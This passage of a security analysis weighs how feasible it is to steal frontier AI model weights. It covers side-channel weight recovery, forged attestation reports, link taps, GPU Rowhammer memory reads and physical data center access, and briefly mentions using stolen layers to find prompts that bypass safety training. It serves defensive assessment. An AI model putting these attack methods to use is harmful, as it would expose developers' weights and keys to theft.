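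Recording at one probe position might take less than three days, if a chip needs 20 milliseconds per token and the attacker wants 12 million traces, as in the EfficientNet test.

The number of probe positions is a bigger problem. A GPU consists of many similar processors, and a probe close to one of them picks up mainly that one. *Kraken*'s tiny test network used four of the Jetson Orin Nano's eight working processors, and each of the four worked with every weight, so a single good position could in theory be enough. According to *Kraken*, larger models will probably need more positions. Nvidia's H100, a data center accelerator, has up to 132 such processors. Spending three days at each of the 132 would take over a year per chip, and a frontier model runs on many chips.

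The recordings would also be enormous. At ten billion samples per second and one byte per sample, 20 milliseconds of signal takes up 200 megabytes, so 12 million traces would take up 2.4 petabytes for every probe position. An attacker could compress the recordings but would have to keep them for repeated analysis, because predicting the signal in a deep layer requires the weights of the layers before it.

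The same dependence lets errors spread. Within one sum, rounding often erases them. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the partial sums were back to normal within a few steps. But a layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so an attacker who gets too much of one layer wrong will make bad predictions for the next. That is probably part of why accuracy collapsed between the first and second layers of EfficientNet.

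The computation needed for analysis does grow in proportion to the number of weights. BarraCUDA took about six minutes of computation per weight. At that rate, analyzing a trillion weights would take a million computers about 11 years.

### The cost of the search

*Kraken* allows a more general estimate, because it gives an upper limit on the number of guesses per weight. The first layer of Llama 3.2 1B has 5,106 plausible values for a weight, which is about 12.3 bits of uncertainty. Each register value also depends on seven other weights. If the attacker can hold the inputs to those seven constant, their combined contribution is one fixed 32-bit number, which the attacker can guess along with the target weight. The total is about 44 bits:

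*2⁴⁴ guesses per weight × 10¹² weights ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ guesses*

The attacker has to check each guess against the measurements. With 4,000 averaged traces, as in Kraken's far-field test, that would mean 7 × 10²⁸ comparisons. Even if each comparison took only one arithmetic operation, the search would take far more computation than training the model. Leading labs rarely publish how much computation they use, but a common rule of thumb is six operations per active weight per training token. For a model that uses all of its trillion weights and trains on 50 trillion tokens, an assumed but plausible amount, the rule gives 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the search would take about 240 times as many. If the model used only 4% of its weights for each token, training would take less computation and the ratio would be about 6,000.

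A thief with that much computing power could train a model instead. But the estimate depends heavily on the method. Nearly all of the computation comes from the unknown 32-bit number, which multiplies the work by 4.3 billion. If an attacker could observe the separate multiplications inside a Tensor Core, they would need only 5,106 guesses per weight. The search would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ comparisons, a tiny fraction of the computation in a training run. Even with 12 million traces instead of 4,000, it would take about one five-thousandth as much computation as training.

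Attackers can also search more efficiently. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered a 32-bit floating-point weight exactly without trying all 4.3 billion patterns. They used only the leading bits of the multiplication's result to find promising regions, then searched those regions in finer and finer steps. With 171 traces, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. The researchers had first recorded 50,000 practice traces with known weights to learn what the signal looks like for different results.

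That experiment was very different from an attack on a GPU. It targeted a single weight, the first one in the network, on a microcontroller running at 7.37 MHz, and the practice traces came from the same board as the attack traces. But searching from coarse to fine could also work on larger chips, and it doesn't depend on the model being small.

The 44-bit limit also favors the attacker by assuming that seven of the eight inputs can be kept constant, which users of a language model can't do. *Kraken* suggests that an attacker might need something as advanced as a laser to force the values. The amount of computation required is therefore a weak argument for or against the attack's feasibility. The attacker may not be able to run the search at all without more detailed measurements of the chip, which would also make the computation manageable.

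### How data centers run large models

Large accelerators do thousands of multiplications at once, and this parallelism can defeat the attack even if the attacker collects more traces. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on an FPGA circuit with an adjustable number of multipliers, using measurements of the whole chip's power draw. All the multipliers received the same input but used different weights. With one multiplier, about 20,000 traces were enough to recover weights. With eight or more, even 100,000 traces weren't enough to recover any reliably. In a noise-free simulation, the limit was about 15 multipliers.

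Averaging over many traces removes ordinary noise but not the interference from the other multipliers, because they respond to the same input as the target and their activity rises and falls with the attacker's predictions. As a result, some wrong weights correlate with the total signal better than the right one does. Brosch and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs a local probe that picks up only a few multipliers.

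A limit of eight can't apply to every chip. Kraken found some information about individual weights using an antenna that picked up emissions from a whole graphics card, which was running far more than eight multiplications at once. When multipliers work on different inputs, their noise is independent, so extra traces do help. Tensor Cores combine several weights with several inputs in one instruction, a mixed case that Brosch and colleagues leave to future research.

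Batching requests can help an attacker who controls the server but hinder one who is just another customer. If the attacker knows every request in the batch, each weight is applied to many known inputs at once, and the attacker can add up the predictions for those inputs. A customer of a public service knows only their own requests, so everyone else's become noise. Kraken's language model experiments avoided this problem by filling the batch with copies of a single input.

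No one appears to have published a weight-recovery attack on a model split across several accelerators, so we can only reason about how splitting would affect one. It mainly hinders the attacker, who has to measure every chip and match up recordings from different machines. To predict what one chip is doing, they may also need weights held by another. But splitting could also help the attacker, because accelerators send each other intermediate results. An attacker who could read these would know the inputs to a deep layer without recovering all the layers before it, which would stop errors from spreading from one layer to the next.

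Mixture-of-experts models are also untested and should also be harder targets. Each expert in Kimi K3 is active for about one token in 56 on average. An attacker who needs 12 million useful recordings of one expert would have to cover nearly 700 million tokens, unless they found prompts that trigger it more often. They would also have to predict which experts are used for each token. Mistakes in earlier layers could make them predict the wrong expert, which would make every calculation for that token useless.

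Low precision mostly helps the attacker. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so there are far fewer to search. Chips usually add up integer products exactly, which removes the rounding problem, and Qaiss and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that networks using integers may be easier to attack. Compression can also reveal some weights. Developers often compress weights in blocks and scale each block so that its largest weight takes the highest or lowest available value. *Kraken* points out that an attacker who knows the block size therefore knows one value in each block before taking any measurements. But chips also tend to pack more low-precision products into each instruction, which makes attacks harder and is why BarraCUDA could not get past sums of four unknown weights.

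### Would an approximate copy be enough?

The best argument against this pessimism is that a thief wants a working model and doesn't need an exact copy. For the eight-layer classifier, 5,000 traces were enough for a working copy, even though some weights were still wrong after 150,000. Many errors in the weights don't affect the model's output. For example, a neuron with the ReLU activation function outputs zero for any negative sum, so an error doesn't matter if the correct and incorrect sums are both negative.

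Some errors do make a copy noticeably worse. Copies made with 6,000 and 7,000 traces were worse than the one made with 5,000 because the attacker had recovered the wrong signs for all the weights behind one of the ten labels. Qaiss and colleagues repaired this with a few labeled images per class. A thief could look for similar mistakes in a stolen language model by comparing its answers with the original's.

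Language models probably tolerate small errors as well, since they still work when developers compress them to four bits per weight. A thief might therefore need only the leading digits of each weight. This reduces the information to extract by only a small factor, and the thief still needs a rough value for nearly every weight. It also doesn't solve the noise problem. At BarraCUDA's noise level, the simulated attack failed in the second layer.

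### What are a few layers worth?

An attacker who can't get the whole model might still get the early layers. They can tell where to stop because the best guess no longer stands out from the others once recovery starts to fail. Qaiss and colleagues tested how useful such a partial copy would be. They kept the recovered layers, reset the rest to random values, and trained the network on up to 50,000 labeled images. For all three networks, the more layers they had recovered, the fewer images they needed to get within about one percentage point of the original's accuracy.

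For a frontier model, the savings would probably be small. The thief would still have to train most of the layers, which contain most of the weights. Anyone can also download all of Kimi K3.1 Pro for free and continue training it, which looks like a much better starting point than the first few layers of a slightly stronger model. A partial copy would have to include most of the network to be more useful than that.

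An attacker can also use a partial copy to help attack the original model. The researchers made tiny changes to images so that the copied network misclassified them, then gave the same images to the original. The more layers the attacker had recovered, the more often the original misclassified them too. An attacker might similarly use part of a language model to find prompts that get past the full model's safety training, but the experiments covered only image classifiers.

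### Fine-tuned open models as a small target

A small number of weights really is enough for the target that *Kraken* considers, an open model that a developer has adapted with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a large one:

*adapted matrix = original matrix + B × A*

If the original matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, a typical choice, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the number in the original matrix.

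The search takes much less computation. For an adaptation with 10 million weights, Kraken's upper limit is about 7 × 10²³ comparisons, or 1/400 of the training run in the earlier example. Errors should also spread less, because the attacker already has a good approximation of every layer. Even if the developer merges the adaptation into the original matrix before running the model, the attacker can subtract the public weights from whatever they recover.

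The evidence that anyone could do this is weak, since Kraken's test on Llama recovered only one weight out of three exactly. An adaptation is also fairly cheap to train, so it's worth stealing mainly if it reflects private data that the thief can't get elsewhere.

LoRA also does little to expose frontier models. If a lab uses it to adapt its own secret model, the added weights are useful only to a thief who has already stolen the base model by some other means and wants to keep up with later versions.

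### Watching neurons switch on and off

*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) describes an attack that doesn't rely on correlation. The attack uses electromagnetic traces only to tell whether a neuron is on or off, then calculates the weights with algebra.

The attack works on ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias. It passes the result on if it's positive and outputs zero otherwise, so it switches exactly where

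*w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b = 0*

The attacker finds one input that turns a neuron on and another that leaves it off, then tries the point halfway between them. Repeating this narrows down the switching point. Each switching point gives one equation, and with as many equations as unknowns, the attacker can solve for the weights up to a common scale. The scale doesn't matter because later layers can compensate for it. The attacker then works out whether each neuron's weights have the right sign and moves on to the next layer.

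Coqueret and colleagues applied this to networks on an ARM Cortex-M7 microcontroller. Their largest extraction was far larger than BarraCUDA's, with a target of 1.7 million weights, and the copy gave the same label as the original for 93.2% of 10,000 test images. However, they assumed that a single trace always reveals a neuron's state correctly, and in their measurements it did so only 85.9% of the time. Finding a switching point takes about 40 such readings, so at that accuracy only 0.2% of the points would be right. A majority vote over 13 traces raises the accuracy of each reading to 99.9% and the share of correct points to 96.1%.

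This attack doesn't scale as well as correlation, because the attacker has to choose new inputs for each neuron instead of reusing the same recordings for all of them. The 1.7-million-weight network took about 67 million queries, or roughly 40 per weight. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a trillion weights would take about 40 trillion. At 13 traces per query, that is about 5 × 10¹⁴ traces, which would take a single machine about 330,000 years at 20 milliseconds each.

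Precision is another obstacle, since small errors in one layer distort the equations for the next. In a short version of the image classifier MobileNet, the largest error grew from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden one. Many language models, including Meta's Llama models, pose a further problem because they use smooth activation functions with no sharp switching point. An attacker also can't give a language model an input halfway between two tokens.

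### Recovering the architecture

Attackers have had more success using side channels to recover a model's architecture, which contains far less information than its weights. A layer's type and size affect how long it takes to run and how it uses memory, so an attacker can infer them without detecting single bits.

Mohammadi and colleagues describe several attacks that need only software on the same machine. Two of them, Deep Cache and Cache Telepathy, use Flush+Reload on ordinary processors. The attacker removes a piece of shared program code from the processor's cache, waits, and then times how long it takes to reload. If it loads quickly, the neural network must have used it in the meantime. An attacker who watches the matrix multiplication routines this way can work out the sequence and dimensions of the layers. Another attack, DeepTheft, infers the architecture from a processor's power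 draw. Qaiss and colleagues note that the power readings available to software may be too coarse for recovering weights.

The architecture of a frontier model would have some value to a rival, particularly if it included an unpublished idea that made training cheaper. Most of the weight-recovery attacks above also assume that the attacker already knows it. But a rival who had only the architecture would still have to pay for the data and the training run. Departing staff are also likely to take a lab's secret designs with them long before anyone reconstructs those designs from cache timings.

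## Can attackers read memory, chip links or encryption keys instead?

The attacks described so far infer the weights from a faint signal. An attacker could instead copy the weights from memory or a wire, or steal an encryption key to decrypt a copy of the model's file. RAND considers key theft an effective use of side channels.

### Why a key is an easier target

A model with a trillion one-byte weights holds as much data as 31 billion 256-bit encryption keys, so a side channel that would take a thousand years to leak the model could leak its key in about a second. The key also stays the same length as models grow.

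An attacker must recover an encryption key exactly, unlike a model's weights. But guesses are easy to check, because the right key decrypts the start of the file into something recognizable. If the side channel leaves 40 of the key's 256 bits uncertain, an ordinary server can try all of the roughly one trillion candidates in hours.

The thief still has to get the encrypted file, for example through a network break-in or from a stolen backup, and copying it takes time. A terabyte takes a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second. If the operator limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, it takes about nine days, during which someone may notice. The thief can also take the file first and the key later. Changing the key doesn't protect a copy that has already been stolen, because that copy still opens with the old key.

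A thief's other option is to pass off their own machine as one of the operator's servers. The operator's systems may then send it both the encrypted file and the key. One purpose of confidential computing is to prevent this.

### How confidential computing protects weights and keys

A server needs the decrypted weights to run a model, so its administrator can normally read them, along with the key. Confidential computing uses the hardware to prevent this. On server processors, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP run a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) in memory that the processor encrypts. The memory encryption keys stay in the processor, and the software that manages the virtual machine never gets them.

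Nvidia extends this to its GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts the PCIe link between the processor and the GPU, as well as the NVLink connections between GPUs. The GPU releases the keys for these links only after attestation, a check on the hardware and software described below. The paper says this protects the weights the entire time, including in GPU memory.

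GPU memory, however, has weaker protection. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that the weights sit in HBM as plaintext. The GPU controls which programs may read them but doesn't encrypt them, because decrypting them for every token would slow the chip too much. Anyone who gets around the access control can read the weights.

Attestation lets a remote computer check that a machine has these protections and is running the expected software. The manufacturer builds a signing key into each processor, which uses it to sign a report on its hardware, firmware and loaded software. The report identifies the software by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes.

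An operator can use these reports to decide who gets a model's decryption key. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST draft, set this up on an Intel TDX virtual machine:

1. The virtual machine creates a public key and a private key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it.
2. The virtual machine gets a signed report from the processor and sends it, with the public key, to an attestation service.
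3. The service checks the report and returns a token that vouches for the machine.
4. The virtual machine sends the token to a key broker, which compares the values in it with the ones the operator has approved. The system that stores the keys then applies its own rules.
5. If both checks succeed, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only the holder of the private key can read it. The virtual machine decrypts the key and then the model.

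With this arrangement, the operator can send a model to someone else's data center and rely on the signed report instead of the staff there. But an attacker who can forge a report can include their own public key in it, and the broker will then encrypt the model's key so that the attacker can decrypt it.

It's unclear how many AI companies work this way. Jain and colleagues believe that most models run without confidential computing, which they say adds 10–20% to response times. *πCreds* (2026), a paper on digital credentials, says that many language model workloads slow down only slightly under confidential computing.

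### Forging the report with a $1,000 device

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes an attack, first published in October 2025, that can forge these reports using a key from a fully updated Intel server. The team built an interposer for DDR5, the current type of server memory, to record traffic between a memory module and the processor. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. This one cost less than $1,000 because the team bought its parts secondhand, used an outdated logic analyzer to record the signals, and needed only tweezers and simple soldering irons to assemble it.

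The interposer records only encrypted data. But Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An observer can't decrypt a value but can tell when it reappears at that address. Intel's earlier design for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel switched to deterministic encryption to support as much as a terabyte on servers.

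To sign a report, software in a protected area of memory does a calculation with a secret number, using a few bits of the number at a time. For each group of bits, it fetches an entry from a small table that it has just filled in. The researchers recorded what each entry looked like in encrypted form, then watched which entries the software fetched. Observing one signature this way was enough to reveal the secret number, from which they could calculate the signing key.

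Their setup could record only one memory channel, and a server with TDX has at least 16. The researchers therefore modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel, and controlled the protected software closely enough to record at the right moments. An attacker must control the machine's software as well as its memory slots, which is easy on a machine they own. A key from the attacker's own server is often enough, because Intel vouches for that server as it does for the target's. The attacker then doesn't need physical access to the target's data center.

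The stolen key certifies the keys that sign individual reports, so the researchers could create their own signing keys and produce valid reports for virtual machines that had no protection.

They also got past GPU attestation, without extracting any key from an Nvidia chip. To check a server with a GPU, a customer needs one report from the processor and another from the GPU. The researchers forged the processor's report and used a genuine GPU report from a different computer. They could then run programs, including a front end for a language model, with no protection while passing Nvidia's attestation. A company that had sent its weights to such a machine would have given them to the machine's owner.

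AMD's newest server processors hide encrypted memory from the software that manages virtual machines, but not from a device on the memory bus. On one of these processors, researchers recovered signing keys that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was using inside a protected virtual machine.

The method suits keys much better than weights. Intel's reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), describes the method as building a dictionary that translates encrypted values back into plain ones, which works for data with few possible values. The processor encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, enough for eight 16-bit weights, and two blocks of weights will almost never be identical. There may be a way around this, since a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracts model weights from patterns in encrypted memory.

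Intel said that physical attacks of this type remain outside what its technology protects against, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Excluding physical attacks makes sense for customers who trust a cloud company to guard its buildings, but Chuang and colleagues found that many services use confidential computing precisely to avoid trusting the operator.

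*πCreds* says that extracting an attestation key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". This is true of a service that accepts any genuine Intel processor. An AI company could give its key broker a list of approved processors, and Chuang and colleagues report that several services have started doing this or checking where a machine is located. With such a list, an attacker can't use a key from their own server. They need one from a listed machine, which means getting an interposer into a guarded building.

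Some attacks don't need an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors, so AMD can't dismiss it as a physical attack. A flaw in how the chip's security processor decrypts its firmware let the researchers run their own code on that processor. A second flaw let them read the secret seed for the chip's attestation keys.

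The table shows what a thief could do with each kind of key.

| Stolen key | What it unlocks | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| File key | The encrypted model file | A copy of the file |
| Attestation key | The file key, if the broker accepts a forged report | A copy of the file and access to the broker |
| Link session key | The traffic on one link during one session | A recording of that link while the model was loading |

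### Tapping a link

A tap on an unencrypted link records the weights themselves, so the attacker needs only a single pass.

In 2021, researchers demonstrated an attack called Hermes that copies a model by reading a chip link. As Jain and colleagues describe it, the attacker inserts a device into the PCIe link and records the packets traveling between the processor and the GPU. Each transfer reveals a memory address as well as data. Software usually loads a model's layers in order into one continuous stretch of memory, so the attacker can work out where each layer starts and reassemble an exact copy of the model. The attacker needs no software on the target machine, and the recording leaves nothing in its logs.

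A fast PCIe link can carry about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, so a one-terabyte model could cross it very quickly:

*1,000 gigabytes ÷ 64 gigabytes per second ≈ 16 seconds*

Loading may be slower in practice. Jain and colleagues saw a peak of only 6 gigabytes per second on a link capable of 32, and at that rate a terabyte would take nearly three minutes to load.

A frontier model is split across many accelerators, however, so no single link to an accelerator carries all of it. If 64 accelerators each hold an equal share, each link carries about 16 gigabytes, and a tap on one captures a sixty-fourth of the model. The thief would need 64 taps, or one tap left in place through many restarts in the hope that the accelerator gets a different share each time. A link closer to storage might carry the whole model, but the file may still be encrypted at that point. A memory tap would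 also miss most of the model. TEE.fail's interposer recorded only one of at least 16 channels, so it would capture only a small part of a model passing through the server's memory.

HBM has no exposed wires, and no one appears to have published a tap on it in a working accelerator. But this doesn't prevent an attack like Hermes, because the weights still have to cross another link to reach the HBM. Switching on Nvidia's confidential computing stops the attack by encrypting that link, so the tap records only ciphertext and the attacker again needs a key.

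Jain and colleagues say that this encryption covers PCIe and NVLink but not the InfiniBand or Ethernet connections between racks, and that one machine without confidential computing breaks the protection for the whole group. An operator can close part of the gap by sending the weights between racks as an encrypted file and decrypting them only on arrival.

### Reading another program's memory

An attacker who can run programs on the same GPU as the model may not need physical access to it. In LeftoverLocals, published in 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf recovered a language model's responses from data left in a GPU's local memory. Local memory is small and holds data for calculations in progress, so it could expose only fragments of the weights at a time.

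Rowhammer can expose much more. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading a cell activates its whole row, which drains a little charge from the rows beside it. The chip restores the charge at regular intervals (every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory). A Rowhammer attack activates a row many times within that interval, which can flip bits in the neighboring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports that this took about 139,000 activations in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, but only 4,800 in LPDDR4, a newer type for mobile devices.

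Manufacturers have responded with chips that look for heavily used rows and refresh their neighbors early. Attackers get around this by also activating many decoy rows, so the chip loses track of the ones that matter.

GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, only damaged models. In 2026, several teams found ways to use bit flips to read memory. They targeted page tables, which keep programs on a GPU from reading each other's data. Each program uses its own set of addresses, which the page tables translate into physical locations in memory. None of a program's addresses lead to another program's data.

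Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, changed where those addresses lead on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The attacker first finds a spot in memory where hammering reliably flips a bit, then manipulates the GPU's driver into putting one of the attacker's own page tables there. Hammering the neighboring rows changes an entry in that table, so one of the attacker's addresses now leads somewhere else. If the attacker has arranged for another of their page tables to be there, their program can edit that table like ordinary data. It can then point the attacker's addresses at any part of the GPU's memory and read or change what is there.

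This let the researchers copy about 16 gigabytes of weights from a running language model in about a minute and a half. That is 1.4 billion bits per second, over 5,000 times the rate needed to take a trillion one-byte weights in a year. They used the stolen weights only to identify which family of open models the victim was running, and left rebuilding a working copy of the model to future research. They also stole encryption keys from an Nvidia library that kept a private key in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds at a time. The attack succeeded in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

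Attacks on a GPU can also reach the host computer. In GPUBreach, Lin, Yan and colleagues took full control of the host by corrupting data that Nvidia's driver accepts from the GPU without checking. Two other attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, gave the attacker access to all of the host's main memory. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), those two work only if the IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach, is switched off. GPUBreach works even when it is on. Control of the host would normally expose any keys in its memory and the weights of every model it loads. Whether GPUBreach works against a GPU in confidential computing mode is unknown.

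### Does error correction stop it?

GPUBreach assumes that the card's error-correcting code, or ECC, is off. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud companies that left it off by default, probably because it takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. With ECC on, the card stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Three flips can cause it to "correct" the data to a wrong value.

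Nvidia recommended ECC as the main defense, and it was enough at first because the early attacks caused few bit flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame it by causing many more flips. Earlier attacks activated the decoy rows as often as the rows next to the target. GPUThor activates the rows next to the target much more often, and times the decoys to coincide with the chip's countermeasures. On four Nvidia cards with ECC off, it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 758 for the best earlier attack.

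With that many flips, some land in the same 16-byte block. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error per hour. Most were double flips. The card detects these and shuts down all its programs, but about 10 milliseconds pass first, and an attacker can use the corrupted page table in that time. If the IOMMU is off, this is long enough to take over the host. The researchers also found one triple flip that the card didn't detect, which let the attacker's program keep running and take over the host even with the IOMMU on. Finding usable flips took about four days, and gaining access to the GPU's memory then took less than two minutes.

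### Are data center chips vulnerable?

All the published successes are on cards with GDDR6 memory, whereas the accelerators for frontier models generally use HBM.

| Nvidia GPU | Memory | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Flips, access to all GPU memory and control of the host, even with ECC on |
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | GDDR6 | Flips with ECC off |
| RTX 3060 | GDDR6 | Flips |
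| A10, L4, L40 | GDDR6 | No flips |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | No flips |
| A30 | HBM2 | No flips |
| A100 | HBM | No flips |

The RTX 3060 result comes from GeForge, which caused 1,171 bit flips on that card, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. The GPUHammer team's website reports the A100 test. Most of the other results are from Lin, Qu and colleagues. The tests included some data center chips (the A10, L4, L40, A30 and A100), but not the H100 or anything newer with HBM.

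HBM isn't immune to Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 activations, far fewer than DDR3 needed. Those tests used special equipment to control the memory directly, without a GPU. The A30 and A100 may have shown no flips only because their defenses stopped these particular hammering patterns. Lin, Qu and colleagues tested just one gigabyte of memory on each card that showed no flips. They also say that the newest HBM has on-chip error correction, which would make flips harder to see but would not stop multi-bit errors. Lin, Yan and colleagues report that Nvidia's notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the GPU generations that may be vulnerable.

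An attack on these chips would still require running a program on the right GPU, so it would be most useful to someone who has a limited account on one of the developer's servers but no access to the weights. It would yield only one GPU's share of the model unless the attacker also took over the host.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

Someone who dumps a GPU's memory gets raw bytes and has to work out how they fit together. Normally this isn't hard, because software stores a model in long, orderly stretches. CloakLM, the defense that Jain and colleagues propose, removes this order by loading the layers in a random sequence and scattering the model across memory in 2-megabyte pieces, which it can rearrange later. It also sends meaningless traffic over the PCIe link to slow down anyone copying the memory through it.

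To test CloakLM, the researchers dumped GPU memory using a modified Nvidia driver, then tried different arrangements of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. They could rebuild unprotected models of up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours, but couldn't rebuild even a 64-megabyte model in that time when CloakLM was protecting it. They also simulated Hermes in software, without a physical tap. The target was a simple two-way classifier, and shuffling its layers reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

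The defense did not measurably slow a model once it was running, but the extra traffic slowed loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, or 18 minutes for a terabyte over a single link. However, the largest model tested had only 30 billion parameters, and it ran on L40S cards, which use GDDR6 rather than HBM.

The extra traffic is a weak obstacle. It raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes. At that rate, an attacker could copy all 192 gigabytes of an accelerator's memory in a little over half an hour.

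The scrambling is also weaker than encryption, because all the weights remain readable in memory. Jain and colleagues say they want to make theft harder and don't claim to make it impossible. They exclude attackers who control the host or can see how the GPU's addresses map to physical memory. The second exclusion may be serious, because Nvidia GPUs keep their page tables in GPU memory, so a complete dump would presumably include the map needed to put the scattered pieces back together. The attacker would then only have to work out the order of the layers, and a large language model typically has at most about a hundred.

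## Could an attacker get close enough to data center hardware?

In the experiments described so far, the researchers who recovered weights from a chip's signals owned the hardware. They could open it, choose its workload and record for days without being challenged. A thief targeting a data center needs some of the same freedom inside someone else's building, and how much depends on the method.

| Method | Where the attacker's equipment must be | What else the attacker needs | Closest published test |
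|---|---|---|---|
| Near-field probe | At the bare chip, for days | A server that runs while open, without its normal cooling | Small Nvidia boards |
| Antenna | Within about a meter | Known inputs and clock frequency | One gaming card |
| Power-line sensor | On the supply to the server or rack | A signal that survives the power electronics | Chips measured on their own circuit boards |
| Interposer | In a memory slot or on a chip link | For memory, control of the server's software | Intel and AMD servers |
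| Shared hardware | Anywhere, with an account on the same GPU | A flaw such as Rowhammer | Workstation cards (limited tests on data center cards failed) |

### Conditions inside an AI rack

Cooling hardware may keep an attacker from placing a probe close enough to the chip. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs that each use over a kilowatt. Coolant carries the heat away through a cold plate, a metal block clamped to the top of the chip, where a near-field probe would go. Horvath and colleagues could cool a bare Jetson chip with a fan because it uses a few tens of watts at most. *Kraken* warns that removing the heat sink can damage even a gaming card or make it shut down, which could give the attack away. An attacker might build a cold plate with a slot for the probe, or try placing the probe beside the chip, since the Jetson Nano leaked near its capacitors. No one seems to have published a test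 of either idea on a data center chip, so the cold plate is a plausible but untested obstacle.

An antenna avoids the problem of the cold plate, but metal around the hardware can weaken the signal. In the *Kraken* experiments, the card ran in the open or behind glass, whereas servers and racks are mostly steel. The most comparable measurements appear in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) study of how inspectors could stop a data center's owner from secretly sending data out. It describes BitJabber, a program that turns a computer's memory into a radio transmitter by accessing it in patterns. The signal carried more than 8 meters from a PC with a glass side, but only about 3 meters from one with a standard metal case. BitJabber also sent 100,000 bits per second through a 15-centimeter concrete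 wall.

Those ranges are for a deliberate signal, which is much easier to receive than an accidental one. To use BitJabber, an attacker must already have software that can read the secret running on the machine. Even then, at 100,000 bits per second, sending 8 trillion bits would take two and a half years, while a 256-bit key would take under 3 milliseconds.

An attacker relying on an accidental signal needs many more traces as distance grows. In open space, the power an antenna receives falls with the square of the distance. If the receiver's own noise is the limit, the number of traces needed rises by the same factor. *Kraken* used 2 million traces at one meter. The same attack would need about 200 million at 10 meters, which would take 46 days to record at 20 milliseconds each. At 100 meters it would need 20 billion, or nearly 13 years of recording, even without walls. A specialized antenna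 would shorten these times, and the researchers expected to need one for longer distances.

The other chips in the rack would add noise. If an antenna picked up 72 GPUs about equally and their activity were unrelated, the attacker might need up to 72 times as many traces as for one GPU. If the GPUs were working on the same requests, extra traces might not help at all, as Brosch and colleagues found with multipliers inside one chip. Nobody appears to have measured this across a rack.

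Changing clock speeds were a smaller problem in the one published measurement. When *Kraken* raised the batch size from 32 to 128, the card's clock went from 2,565 to 2,865 MHz. *Kraken* still detected a weight's influence at the old frequency, with a slightly weaker signal, and tentatively attributes this to the clock jumping between the two speeds.

A power-line sensor can be farther away, perhaps outside the room, but it picks up much less detail. BarraCUDA needed about five billion samples per second, and the power electronics between a GPU and the wall smooth out such rapid changes in power draw. The line also combines the draw of everything connected to it. Recovering individual weights this way therefore looks implausible, although no one seems to have published an attempt on an AI rack. Slower signals do get through. MIRI cites an experiment in which software sent 1,000 bits per second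 down a power line by varying a processor's power use. Again, that rate is enough to steal a key, but sending a terabyte would take over 250 years.

An attacker could get some power readings without entering the data center. Guo and Tomlinson describe the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators monitor and restart a server remotely. It reports temperature, power draw and fan speed, so an attacker who hacked it could use it as a crude power sensor. The readings are probably far too infrequent to reveal weights, but they might show when a model is running and how heavily it is being used.

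### Who could get in

AI data centers have hardware failures every day and sometimes every hour, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Technicians therefore routinely open servers and swap parts, so one more open server may not look suspicious. If an attacker could fit an interposer and its recorder inside the case, a single repair visit might be enough to install them. A probe attack is harder to pass off as a repair because BarraCUDA's recording took ten days, and a rack has cameras and access logs around it. But RAND describes a group that gained access to hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras, and points out that such access could reveal blind spots.

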